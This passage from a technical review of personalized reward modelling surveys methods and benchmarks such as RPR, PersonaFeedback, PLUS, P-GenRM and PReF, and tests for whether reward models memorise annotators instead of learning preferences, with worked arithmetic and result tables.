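The remedy is to train on pairs whose correct order depends on the description. Pitis and colleagues built such a dataset, called reasonable preference reversal (RPR). They started from about 42,000 prompts with no single correct answer. For each prompt, GPT-4 Turbo wrote two criteria and two good responses, so that each criterion favoured a different response. The criteria had to come from unrelated categories, which ruled out simple opposites like "short" and "long". GPT-4 Turbo then wrote a scenario that implied each criterion without stating it. After strict filtering, 10,167 paired records remained for training and 1,000 for testing.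 The researchers themselves judged 100 items with criteria and 100 with scenarios, without seeing the labels, and agreed with 97% and 95% of the labels, respectively.

One prompt is for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. Response A covers vitamin C, manganese and the invention of Hawaiian pizza in Canada, while response B covers sales and market reach. Response A is the right choice if the criterion is nutritional and historical facts, and response B if it is the effect on the food industry.

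Suppose that before training, the model scores A one point above B whatever the description. The two records then carry a total penalty of

−ln σ(1) − ln σ(−1) ≈ 0.31 + 1.31 = 1.63.

Each record pulls on the gap with a strength equal to the probability that the model gave to the wrong response. The nutrition record pulls the gap up with strength 0.27, and the industry record pulls it down with strength 0.73. If the model cannot distinguish the descriptions, both records act on the same gap, which settles at 0, where the total penalty is still 2 ln 2 ≈ 1.39. If it can, the gap can rise to +3 under one description and fall to −3 under the other, and the total penalty drops to about 0.10. Using the description therefore lowers the penalty by about 0.64 per comparison, over three times the largest possible reduction in the 95/5 example.

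Pitis and colleagues trained on one randomly chosen member of each pair of criteria and each pair of scenarios. Either response was equally likely to be the winner, so a model could not learn to predict the winner from the responses alone. They also added 13,333 ordinary comparisons with vague descriptions such as "Overall quality" or "N/A". These preserve the model's general judgement for when nobody has described the user, a purpose similar to that of the generic ID in P-RLHF.

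The table shows the accuracy of the Mistral reward model before and after this training. Multifaceted Bench, a separate dataset in which system prompts serve as the descriptions, tests whether the skill of using a description transfers.

| Test set | Before, no description | Before, with description | After, with description |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPR criteria | 51.0% | 86.7% | 98.5% |
| RPR scenarios | 51.0% | 74.9% | 96.2% |
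| Multifaceted Bench | 51.6% | 67.9% | 78.7% |
| Preference Bench | 89.4% | 91.5% | 91.9% |

The gains are largest where the model has to interpret the description, as in the scenarios, and are close to zero on Preference Bench, where it barely needed the description. Training also made the model more responsive to the request for bad examples. With that request, its agreement with the original labels fell from 50.5% to 29.3% on Preference Bench, but only from 64.8% to 51.8% on Chatbot Arena, so it still gave too little weight to a plain instruction.

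RPR is an easy test by design, since GPT-4 Turbo wrote each response to satisfy one criterion, and real responses seldom differ so neatly.

### Reward models given explicit personas

In *PersonaFeedback*, Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested how well models use a complete description of the user. They expanded 20 real user profiles into 1,700 invented personas, with details such as occupation, personality, habits and interests, and kept 200 for the benchmark. Its 8,298 test cases each contain a persona, a question and two answers. Nine evaluators chose the answer that better suited the persona and was more helpful. Easy cases pair an answer that fits the persona with one that is generic or unsuitable, while hard cases pair two personalised answers for which the evaluators agreed only moderately on the better one.

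The best reward model, a 70-billion-parameter model that had led a general benchmark, chose correctly in 79.0% of cases, compared with 80.0% for GPT-4.1. The lowest-scoring reward model chose correctly in 64.8%. The best one did about as well as GPT-4.1 on general questions but worse on easy questions written for a particular persona, where it scored 85.2% and GPT-4.1 scored 90.6%. On hard cases, both were right about 70% of the time. None of the reward models had been trained specifically on personas, so these results measure how well prompting alone works.

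The scores overstate how much the models use the persona, because a model can do well on the easy questions by picking the more verbose answer. Tao and colleagues used another reward model to estimate each answer's verbosity, and found that the more verbose answer was correct on 84% of the easy persona-specific questions and 61% of the hard ones.

A model could learn the same shortcut from Tao and colleagues' own training data. They made 10,000 pairs in which GPT-4o-mini wrote the chosen answer with the persona in view and the rejected answer without it. Because the personalised answer always wins, a model can learn to prefer answers that look personalised without checking whether they suit the persona. Consistent with this, adding these pairs to general training data for a small Qwen model raised accuracy on persona-specific questions from 33.6% to 85.9% in the easy tier but only from 54.7%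 to 57.1% in the hard tier. Rejected answers written for a different persona would prevent this shortcut.

For chat and reasoning models, Tao and colleagues also replaced the persona with passages retrieved from the user's past activity. The full persona helped, but in most cases the retrieved passages did no better than no user information. In one example, a user from Northeast China asked what to eat after skiing. The retrieved passages mentioned a fat-loss diet but not the region, so the model could not take the cold climate or local food into account.

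### Personalized RewardBench and the trouble with raw history

Most systems have a user's activity history rather than a finished persona. *Personalized RewardBench* tests whether reward models can find the relevant preference in such a history. Its 2,830 questions, each from a different user, come from LaMP-QA, a dataset of personal questions about the arts, lifestyle and society. Each question comes with a rubric listing about five things that the user needed from an answer. Gemini 3 Flash generated two responses to each question, one written to follow the rubric and one written to avoid it. Each user's profile consists of up to ten of their relevant earlier posts.

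Five annotators checked the responses and sent faulty ones back for rewriting. On a scale from 1 to 5, the chosen responses averaged between 4.84 and 4.93 for meeting the rubric, and the rejected ones between 1.44 and 1.49.

Without the profile, many reward models still reached 65% to 75% accuracy, and the best result in any subject was 75.9%. *Personalized RewardBench* attributes this to overlap between personal needs and generally good advice. In one case, the rubric includes help with communicating with a supervisor. The chosen answer encourages a structured conversation with the supervisor, while the rejected answer focuses on technical matters, so any reader would probably prefer the chosen one. The chosen responses also scored 0.4 to 0.7 points higher for helpfulness. Style contributes too, since a simple classifier using only the frequency of words like "the" and "of" was right 61%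 to 65% of the time.

Gemini 3 Flash was right 98% to 99% of the time with the true rubric in its prompt, so its errors without the rubric come from not knowing what the user needs. Pasting the user's earlier posts into the prompt lowered accuracy. A planner, which is a language model trained to read the question and the earlier posts and write the likely rubric for the reward model, undid this loss and often raised accuracy above the level without a profile. Accuracy was still well below the level with the true rubric, perhaps because old posts don't always show what someone needs from a new question.

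Training reward models with a profile gave mixed results. Across five methods and three subjects, adding the profile improved accuracy in 12 of 15 cases for models based on Llama 3.1 8B, but in only 5 of 15 for models based on the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. Without the profile, the smaller models were often more accurate than the larger ones.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, found that models trained to read a user's past comparisons used the content of the history, such as the topics of past questions, but made little use of which responses the user had preferred. When the researchers swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels, so that the history showed a person with opposite tastes, an average of 86% of the predictions that had been correct stayed the same. With their own method, which uses each past comparison to adjust a small part of the model's weights,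 78% of such predictions changed after the swap.

### PLUS: training the summariser with the reward model

An inferred profile replaces the user's raw history with a short text summarizing it, and a few comparisons may be enough to write a useful one. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write profiles of five invented users from samples of their choices. Averaged over the five users, their context-aware model correctly predicted 52.8% of new choices with no profile, 63.7% with a profile based on two comparisons, and 76.2% with one based on 32. It predicted 80.3% with the original profiles, which GPT-4 Turbo had used to produce the choices.

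A summary can be accurate and still omit the detail that predicts the next choice. Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback*, therefore train the summariser to write what the reward model needs. Their method, PLUS, appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026 and works in a loop:

1. The summariser reads a user's past comparisons or conversations and writes a summary z.
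2. The reward model scores two new responses with z in its input. The usual loss, −ln σ(r(chosen | z) − r(rejected | z)), shows how well it predicted the user's choice.
3. The summariser learns by reinforcement learning, with ln σ(r(chosen | z) − r(rejected | z)) as the reward for the whole summary.
4. The reward model trains on the same pairs and summaries, and the loop starts again.

The summariser must be trained with reinforcement learning because it samples its words, and the gradient of the loss cannot pass back through sampling as it can through the reward model's layers.

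In a test where simulated users liked either cats or dogs, an untrained summariser described one user as preferring short, factual information, while the trained summariser described the user as wanting to read about cats and not dogs. Two harder tests used simulated users who cared about different qualities of a response. The results below are for a reward model with 0.5 billion parameters.

| Information about the user | Helpfulness or honesty | Some of four qualities |
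|---|---|---|
| None (pooled model) | 58.1% | 52.7% |
| Past comparisons in the prompt | 59.6% | 57.3% |
| Summary from an untrained summariser | 59.9% | 56.4% |
| Summary from PLUS | 69.4% | 61.8% |
| True preference in words | 69.0% | 71.4% |

With two types of user, the PLUS summary was as useful as the true preference, but with four qualities it recovered only about half of the possible gain. Joint training mattered more than the summariser's size. With a 3-billion-parameter reward model, GPT-4o summaries gave 59.3% and 60.8%, compared with 69.9% and 62.5% for PLUS.

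The large gain on the helpfulness-or-honesty test may not be robust. When Wang and colleagues ran PLUS on two datasets with the same names, it scored 51.8% on that test and 58.9% on the other, within 2 points of their pooled model on both. The two teams' data or training probably differed, because the pooled model scored 49.9% on the helpfulness-or-honesty test for Wang and colleagues but 58.1% for Nam and colleagues.

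To test how well the models handled new users, Nam and colleagues trained them on people who liked cats or dogs and tested them on people who liked birds or rabbits. PLUS was right 93.7% of the time. A model with past comparisons in its prompt was right 72.5% of the time, and VPL, which compresses the comparisons into a vector, was right 44.8% of the time. The training reward doesn't require PLUS's summaries to be true, so a summary could become a disguised user ID, but a code that only meant "cat person" would not have helped with people who liked birds or rabbits. The test was simple, though, because each user's preferences depended on a single animal.

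Gains on real people were smaller. For about 1,000 PRISM participants, the models used five of each person's conversations to predict their choices in a sixth. PLUS reached 62.9% accuracy, compared with 59.8% for the pooled model, 60.1% with past conversations in the prompt and 60.4% for VPL.

Nam and colleagues also gave GPT-4o summaries of 308 participants who were not in the training data. Its answers won 72% of comparisons with its default answers. A reward model given the participants' survey ratings judged the comparisons, so the result measures agreement with stated preferences, not with choices. Some of the gain may not come from personalization, because the preferences in a sample summary, for detailed, factual answers with clear explanations, would suit many people. Giving GPT-4o another participant's summary would show how much of the gain depends on having the right person's summary.

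### P-GenRM: a new persona for each request

PLUS writes its summary without seeing the new prompt. The model in *P-GenRM* reads the new prompt first, so its persona and rubric can differ from one request to the next. Its training has three stages:

1. OpenAI's o3 writes example evaluations using both the user's history and their stated preferences. The model learns to imitate the examples that pass a filter.
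2. The model works from a limited history alone and learns by reinforcement. It earns 1 point for scoring the chosen response higher and up to 0.5 for an evaluation that covers the user's stated preferences, as judged by another language model.
3. Training moves on to harder pairs, with reward only for the correct choice.

An evaluation that chooses the right response and covers 60% of the stated preferences would score 1.3 points, while one that covers all of them but chooses the wrong response would score 0.5. Stated preferences therefore help train the model even if future users supply none.

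On the filtered PRISM data, accuracy was 57.1% after the first stage, 63.8% after the second and 65.3% after the third, which is 2 points above the pooled model's 63.3%. The gain was larger on a filtered set from Chatbot Arena, where the finished system scored 72.7% and the pooled model 67.2%, though each figure has a standard error of about 2 points.

Accuracy rises further if the model writes several rubrics and averages the scores. *P-GenRM* also uses data from similar users. It sorts the written preference analyses into 50 clusters, called prototypes, and adds scores based on the histories of a user's nearest neighbours. Sixteen rubrics for the user and eight from neighbours raised accuracy on PRISM to 68.1%. Thirty-two rubrics for the user alone gave 67.7%, so the neighbours saved computation more clearly than they improved accuracy. Eight rubrics from neighbours alone gave 57.7%, less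 than the pooled model.

*P-GenRM* used LaMP-QA, which was not in the training data, to test its model on new users with short histories. Six language models answered the questions, and three stronger models ranked the six using the users' rubrics. P-GenRM's ranking had an average correlation of 0.64 with theirs, compared with 0.52 for the untrained Llama model of the same size and 0.62 for the much larger Qwen3-235B. With six items to rank, a correlation can only change in steps of about 0.06. P-GenRM was one step ahead of Qwen3-235B in two subjects and one step behind in the third, which is too small a difference to show an advantage with new users.

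## Testing whether the model has memorised its raters

Annotator IDs are meant to let a reward model store each rater's taste. But the model may also store patterns that predict a rater's choices within the dataset and fail outside it. This can happen when a rater usually asks about one topic. Suppose rater 12 asked only about religion and always preferred the more neutral answer. A model that learns "rater 12 likes neutral answers" will do well on all of that person's test items, because they are about religion too. It may pick the wrong answer when the same person asks for a film recommendation.

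A rater's use of the scale can also matter. A habit of rating everything high or low cancels out in comparisons, but if developers give more weight to pairs with a large difference in ratings, the pairs from people who use the whole scale will tend to get more weight.

The model can also learn which batch a rater came from. People who joined a study at the same time may share instructions, a level of education or a set of subjects, so an ID or a description can become a proxy for the batch.

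### Known raters and new raters

Two common ways to build a test set are an instance split, which tests the model on new items from annotators included in training, and an annotator split, which tests it on annotators left out of training entirely. A model that has memorised its raters' topics or habits will score well on an instance split.

PRISM needs particular care because its participants wrote their own prompts. Someone's six conversations may all concern the same religion or the same country's politics, so a model may be able to identify the author from a prompt even without an ID. Splitting the pairs at random also leaks answers, because pairs from the same prompt can share responses. If the training data contain "A over B" and "B over C", they imply the answer to a test pair of A and C. Splitting by person removes both leaks, while splitting by conversation removes only the second,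 because the person's usual topics still appear in both the training and test data.

Researchers encountered this problem before personalised reward models existed. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019) examined datasets in which annotators wrote the examples themselves and found that a model could often recognise who wrote an example. On OpenBookQA, a question-answering dataset, accuracy was up to 23 points lower on questions by unseen annotators than on a random split.

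Deng and colleagues ran both splits on a task close to reward modelling, in which 1,059 people judged which of two short texts was funnier. For known annotators, learned embeddings raised accuracy from 54.3% to 58.2%. For new annotators, accuracy was 54.3% without the embeddings and 53.5% with them.

That second result is not a sign of memorisation, because an ID cannot help with someone the model has never seen. Testing on new annotators is fair for descriptions, since a model that has learned what a description means should be able to apply it to new people. A fairer test of an ID uses known raters on unfamiliar topics. In PRISM, for example, a developer could train on each person's four conversations about values and controversies and test on the two where they chose the subject.

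### IDs and demographics on five rating tasks

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) compared IDs with demographics on both splits. They combined five datasets in which people in the United States rated how intimate, offensive, polite, safe or positive a text was. Together, the datasets contain 147,297 ratings of 21,632 texts by 2,614 annotators.

They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B with a prediction head, the design that most reward models use. However, the model predicted one person's rating of one text, and none of the tasks involved choosing between two responses. It received one of four inputs:

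- the text alone;
- the text and the annotator's race, age, gender and education;
- the text and an ID, written out in words such as "unique identifier 72";
- the text, the attributes and the ID.

The researchers trained each version 30 times with different random seeds to detect small differences. They scored the predictions so that rare ratings counted as much as common ones.

On the instance split, adding the attributes improved predictions slightly on all five tasks, and adding the ID improved them much more. Giving the model both was no better than giving it the ID alone, so the attributes added nothing useful beyond the ID. On the annotator split, neither the attributes nor the IDs made a noticeable difference. A smaller check with another model, Mistral 7B, showed the same pattern on the instance split for two of the tasks.

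The attributes failed on new people, although a model that had learned how, say, older women tend to rate offensive comments should have predicted better for older women outside its training data. Orlikowski and colleagues suspected that the model was using the combination of attributes to identify individuals. To test this, they returned to the instance split and compared annotators whose combination nobody else shared with annotators who had one of the most common combinations. The attributes gave large gains for the unique annotators and no consistent gain for the others.

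IDs also brought the model's predictions closer to the real spread of ratings on texts that divided the annotators. Some of the advantage of IDs may still come from scale habits, so the size of the gain doesn't transfer to reward models. The finding about unique profiles is more likely to transfer, because it concerns how a model uses its input.

### How easily a profile becomes an ID

Simple arithmetic shows why four attributes can identify so many people. Three genders, five racial groups, ten age bands and three levels of education make 3 × 5 × 10 × 3 = 450 combinations. Suppose that all 450 are equally likely and that there are 262 raters, the number in the offensiveness dataset. Each of the other 261 raters misses a given person's combination with probability 449/450, so the chance that nobody shares it is

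(449/450)^261 ≈ 0.56.

About 56% of the raters would be unique. Adding another attribute with four equally likely values would raise the number of combinations to 1,800 and the share of unique raters to about 86%.

Real profiles are less evenly spread, which lowers the share. In the offensiveness data, 17 of the 262 raters were white women in their fifties with a college degree. The share also falls as the number of raters grows. For the 1,481 raters in the sentiment dataset, the same formula gives about 4%. The real figure was below 6%, since all the unique profiles together had fewer raters than the most common profile, which had 86.

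Free-text descriptions, whether written by raters or inferred from their choices by a language model, are nearly always unique, however many raters there are. Two participants in PRISM, for example, will almost never write the same system string. A text-conditioned reward model can therefore memorise its raters too, by treating each description as a long ID and linking it to one person's choices without learning what the wording means. Mireshghallah and colleagues showed that language models can do this even with strings of random tokens. Good results on an instance split cannot show whether a reward model has memorised its raters in this way.

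### Memorisation without an ID

Reward models can pick up facts about raters even when they receive neither an ID nor a description. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, studied this with a measure called counterfactual memorisation. For a given pair of responses, let p be the probability that the model gives to the person's actual choice. Then

counterfactual memorisation = (average p when the pair is in the training data) − (average p when it is not).

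If a model gives the right choice a probability of 0.95 when trained on the pair and 0.93 when trained without it, the score is 0.02, and the model can get the pair right from general rules. If the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.40, the score is 0.55, and the model could get the pair right only by memorising it.

Estimating both averages requires many models. For each of two datasets, Verhoeven and colleagues trained 25 small pooled reward models, each on a different subset of the data. They divided the data by user, so that all of a person's pairs were included in 20 of the subsets and left out of the other five. They wanted to see what the models would memorise, so they trained for three passes, although one pass gave the best accuracy on new data.

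The two datasets were PRISM and the English part of Community Alignment, a 2025 dataset in which people pick the best of four responses by the same language model. The researchers then fitted a small network to predict a pair's memorisation score from features of the responses and the user, and calculated how much each group of features changed the prediction.

In PRISM, user traits such as age, education and religion contributed only 0.06 on average, compared with 0.45 for the identity of the language models that wrote the responses and 0.25 for the difference between the user's two ratings. In Community Alignment, user traits contributed 0.19, second only to the strength of the preference, which contributed 0.47. All the responses there came from one model, so differences between models could not contribute.

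Most of the effect of user traits in Community Alignment came from people with at most a secondary education. The reward models predicted these people's choices much less well when their data were absent from training. Verhoeven and colleagues found that this group did not differ from the others in command of English or in topics, but that nearly everyone in it had joined in a second recruitment wave, which aimed to add people with less education. They concluded that the models were memorising an artefact of how the dataset was built.

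This explanation is plausible but hard to prove. Education and recruitment wave overlap almost completely in these data, so a real difference in taste would produce the same pattern. The analysis is also correlational and uses only five held-out runs per user. Even so, the models picked up some information about the group from prompts and choices alone, and an annotator ID would make that information far easier to store.

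### Five checks

The checks below go from the most basic to the most specific. They apply once the ID or description has improved accuracy on known raters.

| Check | Reassuring result | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Hold out annotators | Descriptions still improve accuracy | The improvement disappears, so the descriptions may have worked as IDs |
| Shuffle the IDs before training | The improvement disappears | The improvement remains, so it came from the extra parameters |
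| Swap descriptions between similar people | Accuracy falls | Accuracy stays the same, so the model may rely on topic alone |
| Paraphrase the descriptions | Scores barely change | Accuracy falls, so the model relied on exact wording |
| Compare unique with common profiles | Both groups benefit | Only people with unique profiles benefit |

Holding out individuals at random may not be enough, because the model can still use what it learned about a recruitment wave if other people from that wave remain in the training data. Verhoeven and colleagues recommend holding out whole groups of users or all responses from certain language models.

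A developer should shuffle the IDs by assigning them at random to individual records and then retrain the model, which breaks the link between an ID and one person's choices. The new model has as many parameters as the old one, but none of its IDs points to a single person. Renaming worker 7 as worker 12 throughout the data changes nothing, because the label was arbitrary. Giving a trained model the wrong ID at test time takes less compute and shows whether it uses the IDs at all, but accuracy could drop because the model has lost information about either the rater's taste or the topics that rater saw.

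The same test can be applied to demographic groups. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) started with a model that had a separate output layer for each of 5,002 annotators, who had rated comments for toxicity. The researchers added a shared layer for each demographic group, then trained another version with annotators assigned to the groups at random. Without the random version, any small gain from the extra layers could have been mistaken for knowledge about the groups. For women, the model scored between 62.2 and 62.4 out of 100 whether it used real gender groups, random groups or none. Age, education and sexual orientation gave no significant differences either.

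Swapping users' descriptions or histories is a popular test of personalisation, but the results are easy to misread. Another person's history usually covers other topics, so a fall in accuracy may only show that the model now has irrelevant text. Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, on the task of sorting news articles into 15 categories. The task is not reward modelling, but the logic of the test is the same. Their model compressed six of a user's past articles into a few vectors and used them to help classify a new one.

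| History given to the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% |
| Articles by other people, matched for category and content | 78.4% |
| A similar user's | 75.8% |
| A random user's | 69.2% |
| None, in a model trained without histories | 77.1% |

Replacing a user's history with a random user's lowers the score by 10.1 points, but this drop overstates the benefit of personalisation. The user's own history adds only 2.3 points over a model that never had one, and most of the drop reflects the harm done by a misleading history. When the researchers gave the model only the category labels of the past articles, without their text, the random swap still caused a drop 86% as large.

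They then trained on half of the users and tested on everyone. The user's own history beat a similar user's by 3.2 points for people in the training data, but by only 0.65 points for new people, too little to distinguish from zero. Swapping in a random user's history still lowered performance by 7.9 points for the new people, so that result alone would have suggested that the model had captured a great deal about them.

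In another experiment, Romanova and colleagues replaced each user's history with that of a similar stranger, keeping the same stranger throughout training and testing. Accuracy was 78.9%, almost as high as with the right histories, and it fell to 76.1% when they restored each user's own history. The model may have learned to use the stranger's history as an ID, but the experiment could not rule out that it also learned from the stranger's topics. Repeating the experiment with written descriptions would directly test whether a reward model uses them as IDs.

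A good swap therefore changes the person but keeps the topic. *Less Is Personal* (2026) uses a graded series of swaps, from replacing single records with similar ones by other people to exchanging whole profiles. Some records have no close match, so the strictest comparison covers only part of the data. Wang and colleagues' method avoids this problem for histories made of comparisons, because exchanging the "chosen" and "rejected" labels reverses the person's apparent preferences without changing the topics.

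A description and its paraphrase, such as "I want short answers with sources" and "Keep it brief and cite where things come from", should lead to nearly the same scores. If only the original wording improves accuracy, the model has linked that wording to a person. This test can miss a model that identifies raters from facts in their descriptions. A paraphrase of "a 34-year-old nurse in Leeds" still contains an age, a job and a city, which may point to one rater. Changing the details to "a health worker in her thirties in the north of England" removes most of the identifying information but keeps nearly everything that could affect a preference.

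Comparing unique with common profiles needs no new training, only a count of how many raters share each profile. This works for demographics and survey answers, but with free text nearly every profile is unique, so there is no common group to compare. A gain limited to unique profiles could also arise without memorisation. Orlikowski and colleagues themselves suggest that people with rare combinations of attributes, such as an older woman with a graduate degree, may have had experiences that shape their judgements more strongly. An annotator split can help to distinguish this effect from memorisation, because a real effect of experience should also appear in new people with similar backgrounds, if the data contain enough of them.

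### A study in which demographics beat IDs

Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, reached the opposite ranking. They trained RoBERTa, a language model with 123 million parameters, on the same toxicity ratings used in *Jury Learning* to predict individual ratings of offensiveness from 0 to 4. The model could also receive the rater's ID, a sentence about their demographics, or a sentence about their survey answers, such as whether they considered toxic comments a problem.

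| Information about the rater | Average error in points |
|---|---|
| None | 0.88 |
| ID | 0.92 |
| Demographics | 0.79 |
| Survey answers | 0.79 |
| Demographics and survey answers | 0.69 |
| Demographics, survey answers and ID | 0.74 |

The IDs probably failed because of how the model received them. Fleisig and colleagues put the ID into the text, and they suggest that a language model makes poor use of a meaningless label. Deng and colleagues saw the same harm with models of this type, but found that learned embeddings helped. With the same demographics and IDs, the error was 0.80 for Fleisig and colleagues and 0.61 for *Jury Learning*, which used embeddings. IDs in the text worked for Orlikowski and colleagues in 2025, but their model was about 65 times larger than Fleisig and colleagues' model and had at least twice as many ratings per person as the roughly 20 in the earlier study.

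It is harder to tell what the model learned from the descriptions. Fleisig and colleagues' data had no rater IDs, so they assigned one to each distinct set of demographic and survey answers. Fewer than 9% of these sets belonged to more than one rater, so the full description was almost an ID itself, in a form that RoBERTa could process more easily. They also split the data by comment, so nearly every rater in the test set also had ratings in the training set. A model could therefore lower its error by recognising individual raters.

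A further experiment suggests that recognising individual raters does not explain all of the gain. A model given only a rater's race, use of social media and opinion on whether toxic posts are a problem had an error of 0.79, as low as with full demographics. On average, 31 raters shared each combination of these three answers, too many for the combination to identify one person. The error fell further, to 0.69, only with the full set of answers, which nearly always identifies one person, so recognition may explain that part of the gain.

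Even the 0.09-point gain from the three answers is uncertain, because the results can vary by more than that for no clear reason. Telling the model only the rater's gender raised the error by 0.12 points, from 0.88 to 1.0, although the model could have ignored that information. Several training runs on an annotator split would show how much of the gain is real.

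## Predicting the preferences of people outside the training data

An ID gives a reward model no information about someone whose choices were not in its training data. A developer can add a row to the embedding table for a new person, but that row holds only random starting values.

The remaining options require different amounts of information from the new person. A generic embedding requires none, and a description requires a few sentences. If the person provides a handful of choices, a developer can either fit a small set of weights to those choices or run them through an encoder that outputs a user vector.

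### Falling back on the generic embedding

P-RLHF gives an unknown user the generic embedding e_0, so it effectively acts as a pooled model. In the experiment with simulated length preferences, Li and colleagues found that it matched the pooled model's accuracy on raters absent from the training data and wrote summaries of about the same length. They consider this correct, because a model with no information about a person can do no better than follow the general preference.

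A model without a generic embedding can instead use the average of its known users' weights, as Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) suggest in *PAL*. They compare this to Netflix's recommendations for a new account. The average can differ from a generic embedding because pooled training counts a rater with 2,000 comparisons a hundred times as much as one with 20, while an average over users counts them equally.

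### What a statement is worth

A written description can be used before the user has made any choices, so it is the only personal information available in a first conversation. It helps only if the model has learned what the words imply about preferences. Orlikowski and colleagues, for instance, found that demographics made no noticeable difference in predictions for annotators outside the training data.

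This hypothetical example compares a person's self-description with a choice between answers as evidence of what they prefer. Suppose that 30% of people prefer short answers and the rest prefer long ones, and that each choice matches the person's preference 80% of the time. Suppose also that, when invited to describe themselves, 60% of those who prefer short answers ask for brevity, as do 30% of those who prefer long ones.

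The odds that a new person prefers short answers start at 30 to 70, or 0.43. People with this preference choose the short answer 80% of the time, compared with 20% for everyone else, so one such choice multiplies the odds by 4. They are also twice as likely as others to ask for brevity, so a request for it multiplies the odds by 2.

| Evidence about the person | Odds multiplied by | Probability of preferring short answers |
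|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 30% |
| A request for brevity | 2 | 46% |
| One short choice | 4 | 63% |
| A request and one short choice | 8 | 77% |
| Three short choices | 64 | 96% |

Two independent pieces of evidence as strong as the request would equal one observed choice. After the request, the probability that the person prefers the shorter answer is still below 50%, so a model that must choose between the two still picks the long one. Its accuracy on the person's next choice is therefore 62% with or without the request. Knowing one earlier choice raises that to 68%, and knowing the person's type for certain would raise it to 80%.

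Different assumptions can reverse the ranking. If 90% of the people who prefer short answers asked for brevity and only 10% of the others did, the request would multiply the odds by 9 and provide as much information as about one and a half choices. Real responses also differ in accuracy and tone, so a choice may reveal less about length than it does in the example. If a choice matched the person's taste in length only 60% of the time, it would multiply the odds by 1.5, less than the original request does.

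### Fitting a few weights

A full user embedding can have tens of thousands of numbers, far too many to learn from ten choices. Several methods from 2025 cut this down by assuming that everyone's reward is a mixture of the same few reward functions:

r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y) = w_u1 φ_1(x, y) + … + w_uK φ_K(x, y).

This is the P-RLHF variant in which the user's vector supplies the final weights, with the number of weights kept small. φ is a network with K outputs, each of which scores the response in a different way, and w_u is a list of K weights for user u. The developer doesn't specify what each output should measure. Training fits φ and the known raters' weights together. For a new person, the developer freezes φ and fits only that person's weights.

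For each of the person's choices, let d be φ(chosen) − φ(rejected), the difference between the two responses on each shared function. The developer then looks for the weights w that minimise

−Σ ln σ(w · d) + (β/2) ‖w‖²,

where the sum runs over the choices and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. This is logistic regression, a standard method with a single best solution that a computer finds in a fraction of a second.

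The last term is a penalty that limits how far a few choices can move the weights. Suppose there is one shared function, the chosen response scores 1 point higher on it every time, and β is 1. After one choice, the fitted weight is 0.40, which gives a 60% probability that the person will choose the same way again. The probability rises to 76% after five choices and 89% after 20. Without the penalty, the weight would grow without limit after a single choice, and the predicted probability would approach 100%.

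In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) use this fitting step in a method called PReF. They found that learning φ is harder than fitting the weights. Doubling φ and halving every weight leaves all rewards unchanged, so the scale cannot be determined from the training data, and results varied widely between runs. They made training more stable by penalising large weights and by starting from a singular value decomposition, which summarises a large table with a few patterns. Here, the table has a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses.

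That starting point requires many people to have judged the same pairs, but PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore used language models to simulate the participants, producing 50 judgements per prompt. On these data, using more than about six shared functions brought little further gain when each new user supplied 40 choices.

PReF also selects which pairs to show a new person. If the answers so far show how much someone cares about length but not how much they care about formality, the next pair should differ in formality. Picking the pair with the most uncertain outcome gave the same performance after 15 choices as random pairs did after more than 40.

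In a trial with 28 volunteers, each person made 15 choices for PReF to learn from and then 15 more for the test, without knowing when the test began. They preferred the personalised answer to GPT-4o's default in 67% of the test comparisons (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). PReF learned the shared functions entirely from simulated users, so something it learned from them carried over to real people. But the trial did not compare answers tuned to the right volunteer with answers tuned to another one, so some of the changes may have been popular with everybody.

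Shenfeld and colleagues also compared personalising from users' choices with personalising from their written statements. A model given the system prompts that PRISM participants had written for themselves won 61.9% of comparisons with its non-personalised answers. PReF won 76.7% after five choices and 80.2% after ten. However, simulated participants judged the answers and also made the choices that PReF learned from, whereas the real participants had written the system prompts. PReF was therefore fitted to the same simulated participants who judged it.

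### Why the shared functions need IDs

A simpler approach would be to refit the last layer of an ordinary pooled reward model to each new person. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, tested this against their own reward-feature model, which has the same form as PReF. They defined 13 measurable properties of a response, such as its length or its number of adverbs, and simulated users who either liked or disliked each one, which allows 2^13 = 8,192 different users. The models never saw these properties and had to learn their own features from the simulated users' choices.

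The researchers then tested the models on 500 users who were not in the training data, with ten choices from each. The reward-feature model predicted about 70% of their preferences. The pooled model with a refitted last layer did no better than the original pooled model, because its features were learned from data that didn't show which choices came from the same person. Annotator IDs in the training data therefore help predict the preferences of people outside it, because they let the model learn which properties people disagree about.

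Two alternatives did worse. Small neural networks with personal parameters had too many parameters to fit from ten choices. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, two general-purpose models from 2024, read the ten choices in their prompts and predicted no better than chance. The second result is weak evidence about current models, and tastes such as a dislike of adverbs are hard to spot in ten examples.

In a more realistic test, Barreto and colleagues used existing reward models as the users, holding out one at a time. With 50 choices from the held-out model, the reward-feature model matched or beat the pooled model in most cases. They had removed examples on which nearly all users agreed, so the advantage would be smaller on ordinary data.

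### The baseline behind PAL's 36% gain

PAL also requires the weights to be nonnegative and add up to 1, so each user is a blend of K typical users, or prototypes. In one version, PAL-B, each prototype has its own way of scoring responses, and the user's score is the weighted average of the prototypes' scores. In the other, PAL-A, each prototype is an ideal point in a space of responses. The user's own point is the weighted average of these points, and responses closer to it score higher.

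Chen and colleagues report that PAL is "36% more accurate for unseen users" than the previous best method, P-DPO, on the TL;DR data with simulated length preferences.

| Model | Choices from each new user | Seen users | Unseen users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled DPO | 0 | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| P-DPO, offsets | 0 | 91.0% | 55.3% |
| P-DPO, mix of five vectors | 0 | 91.1% | 54.6% |
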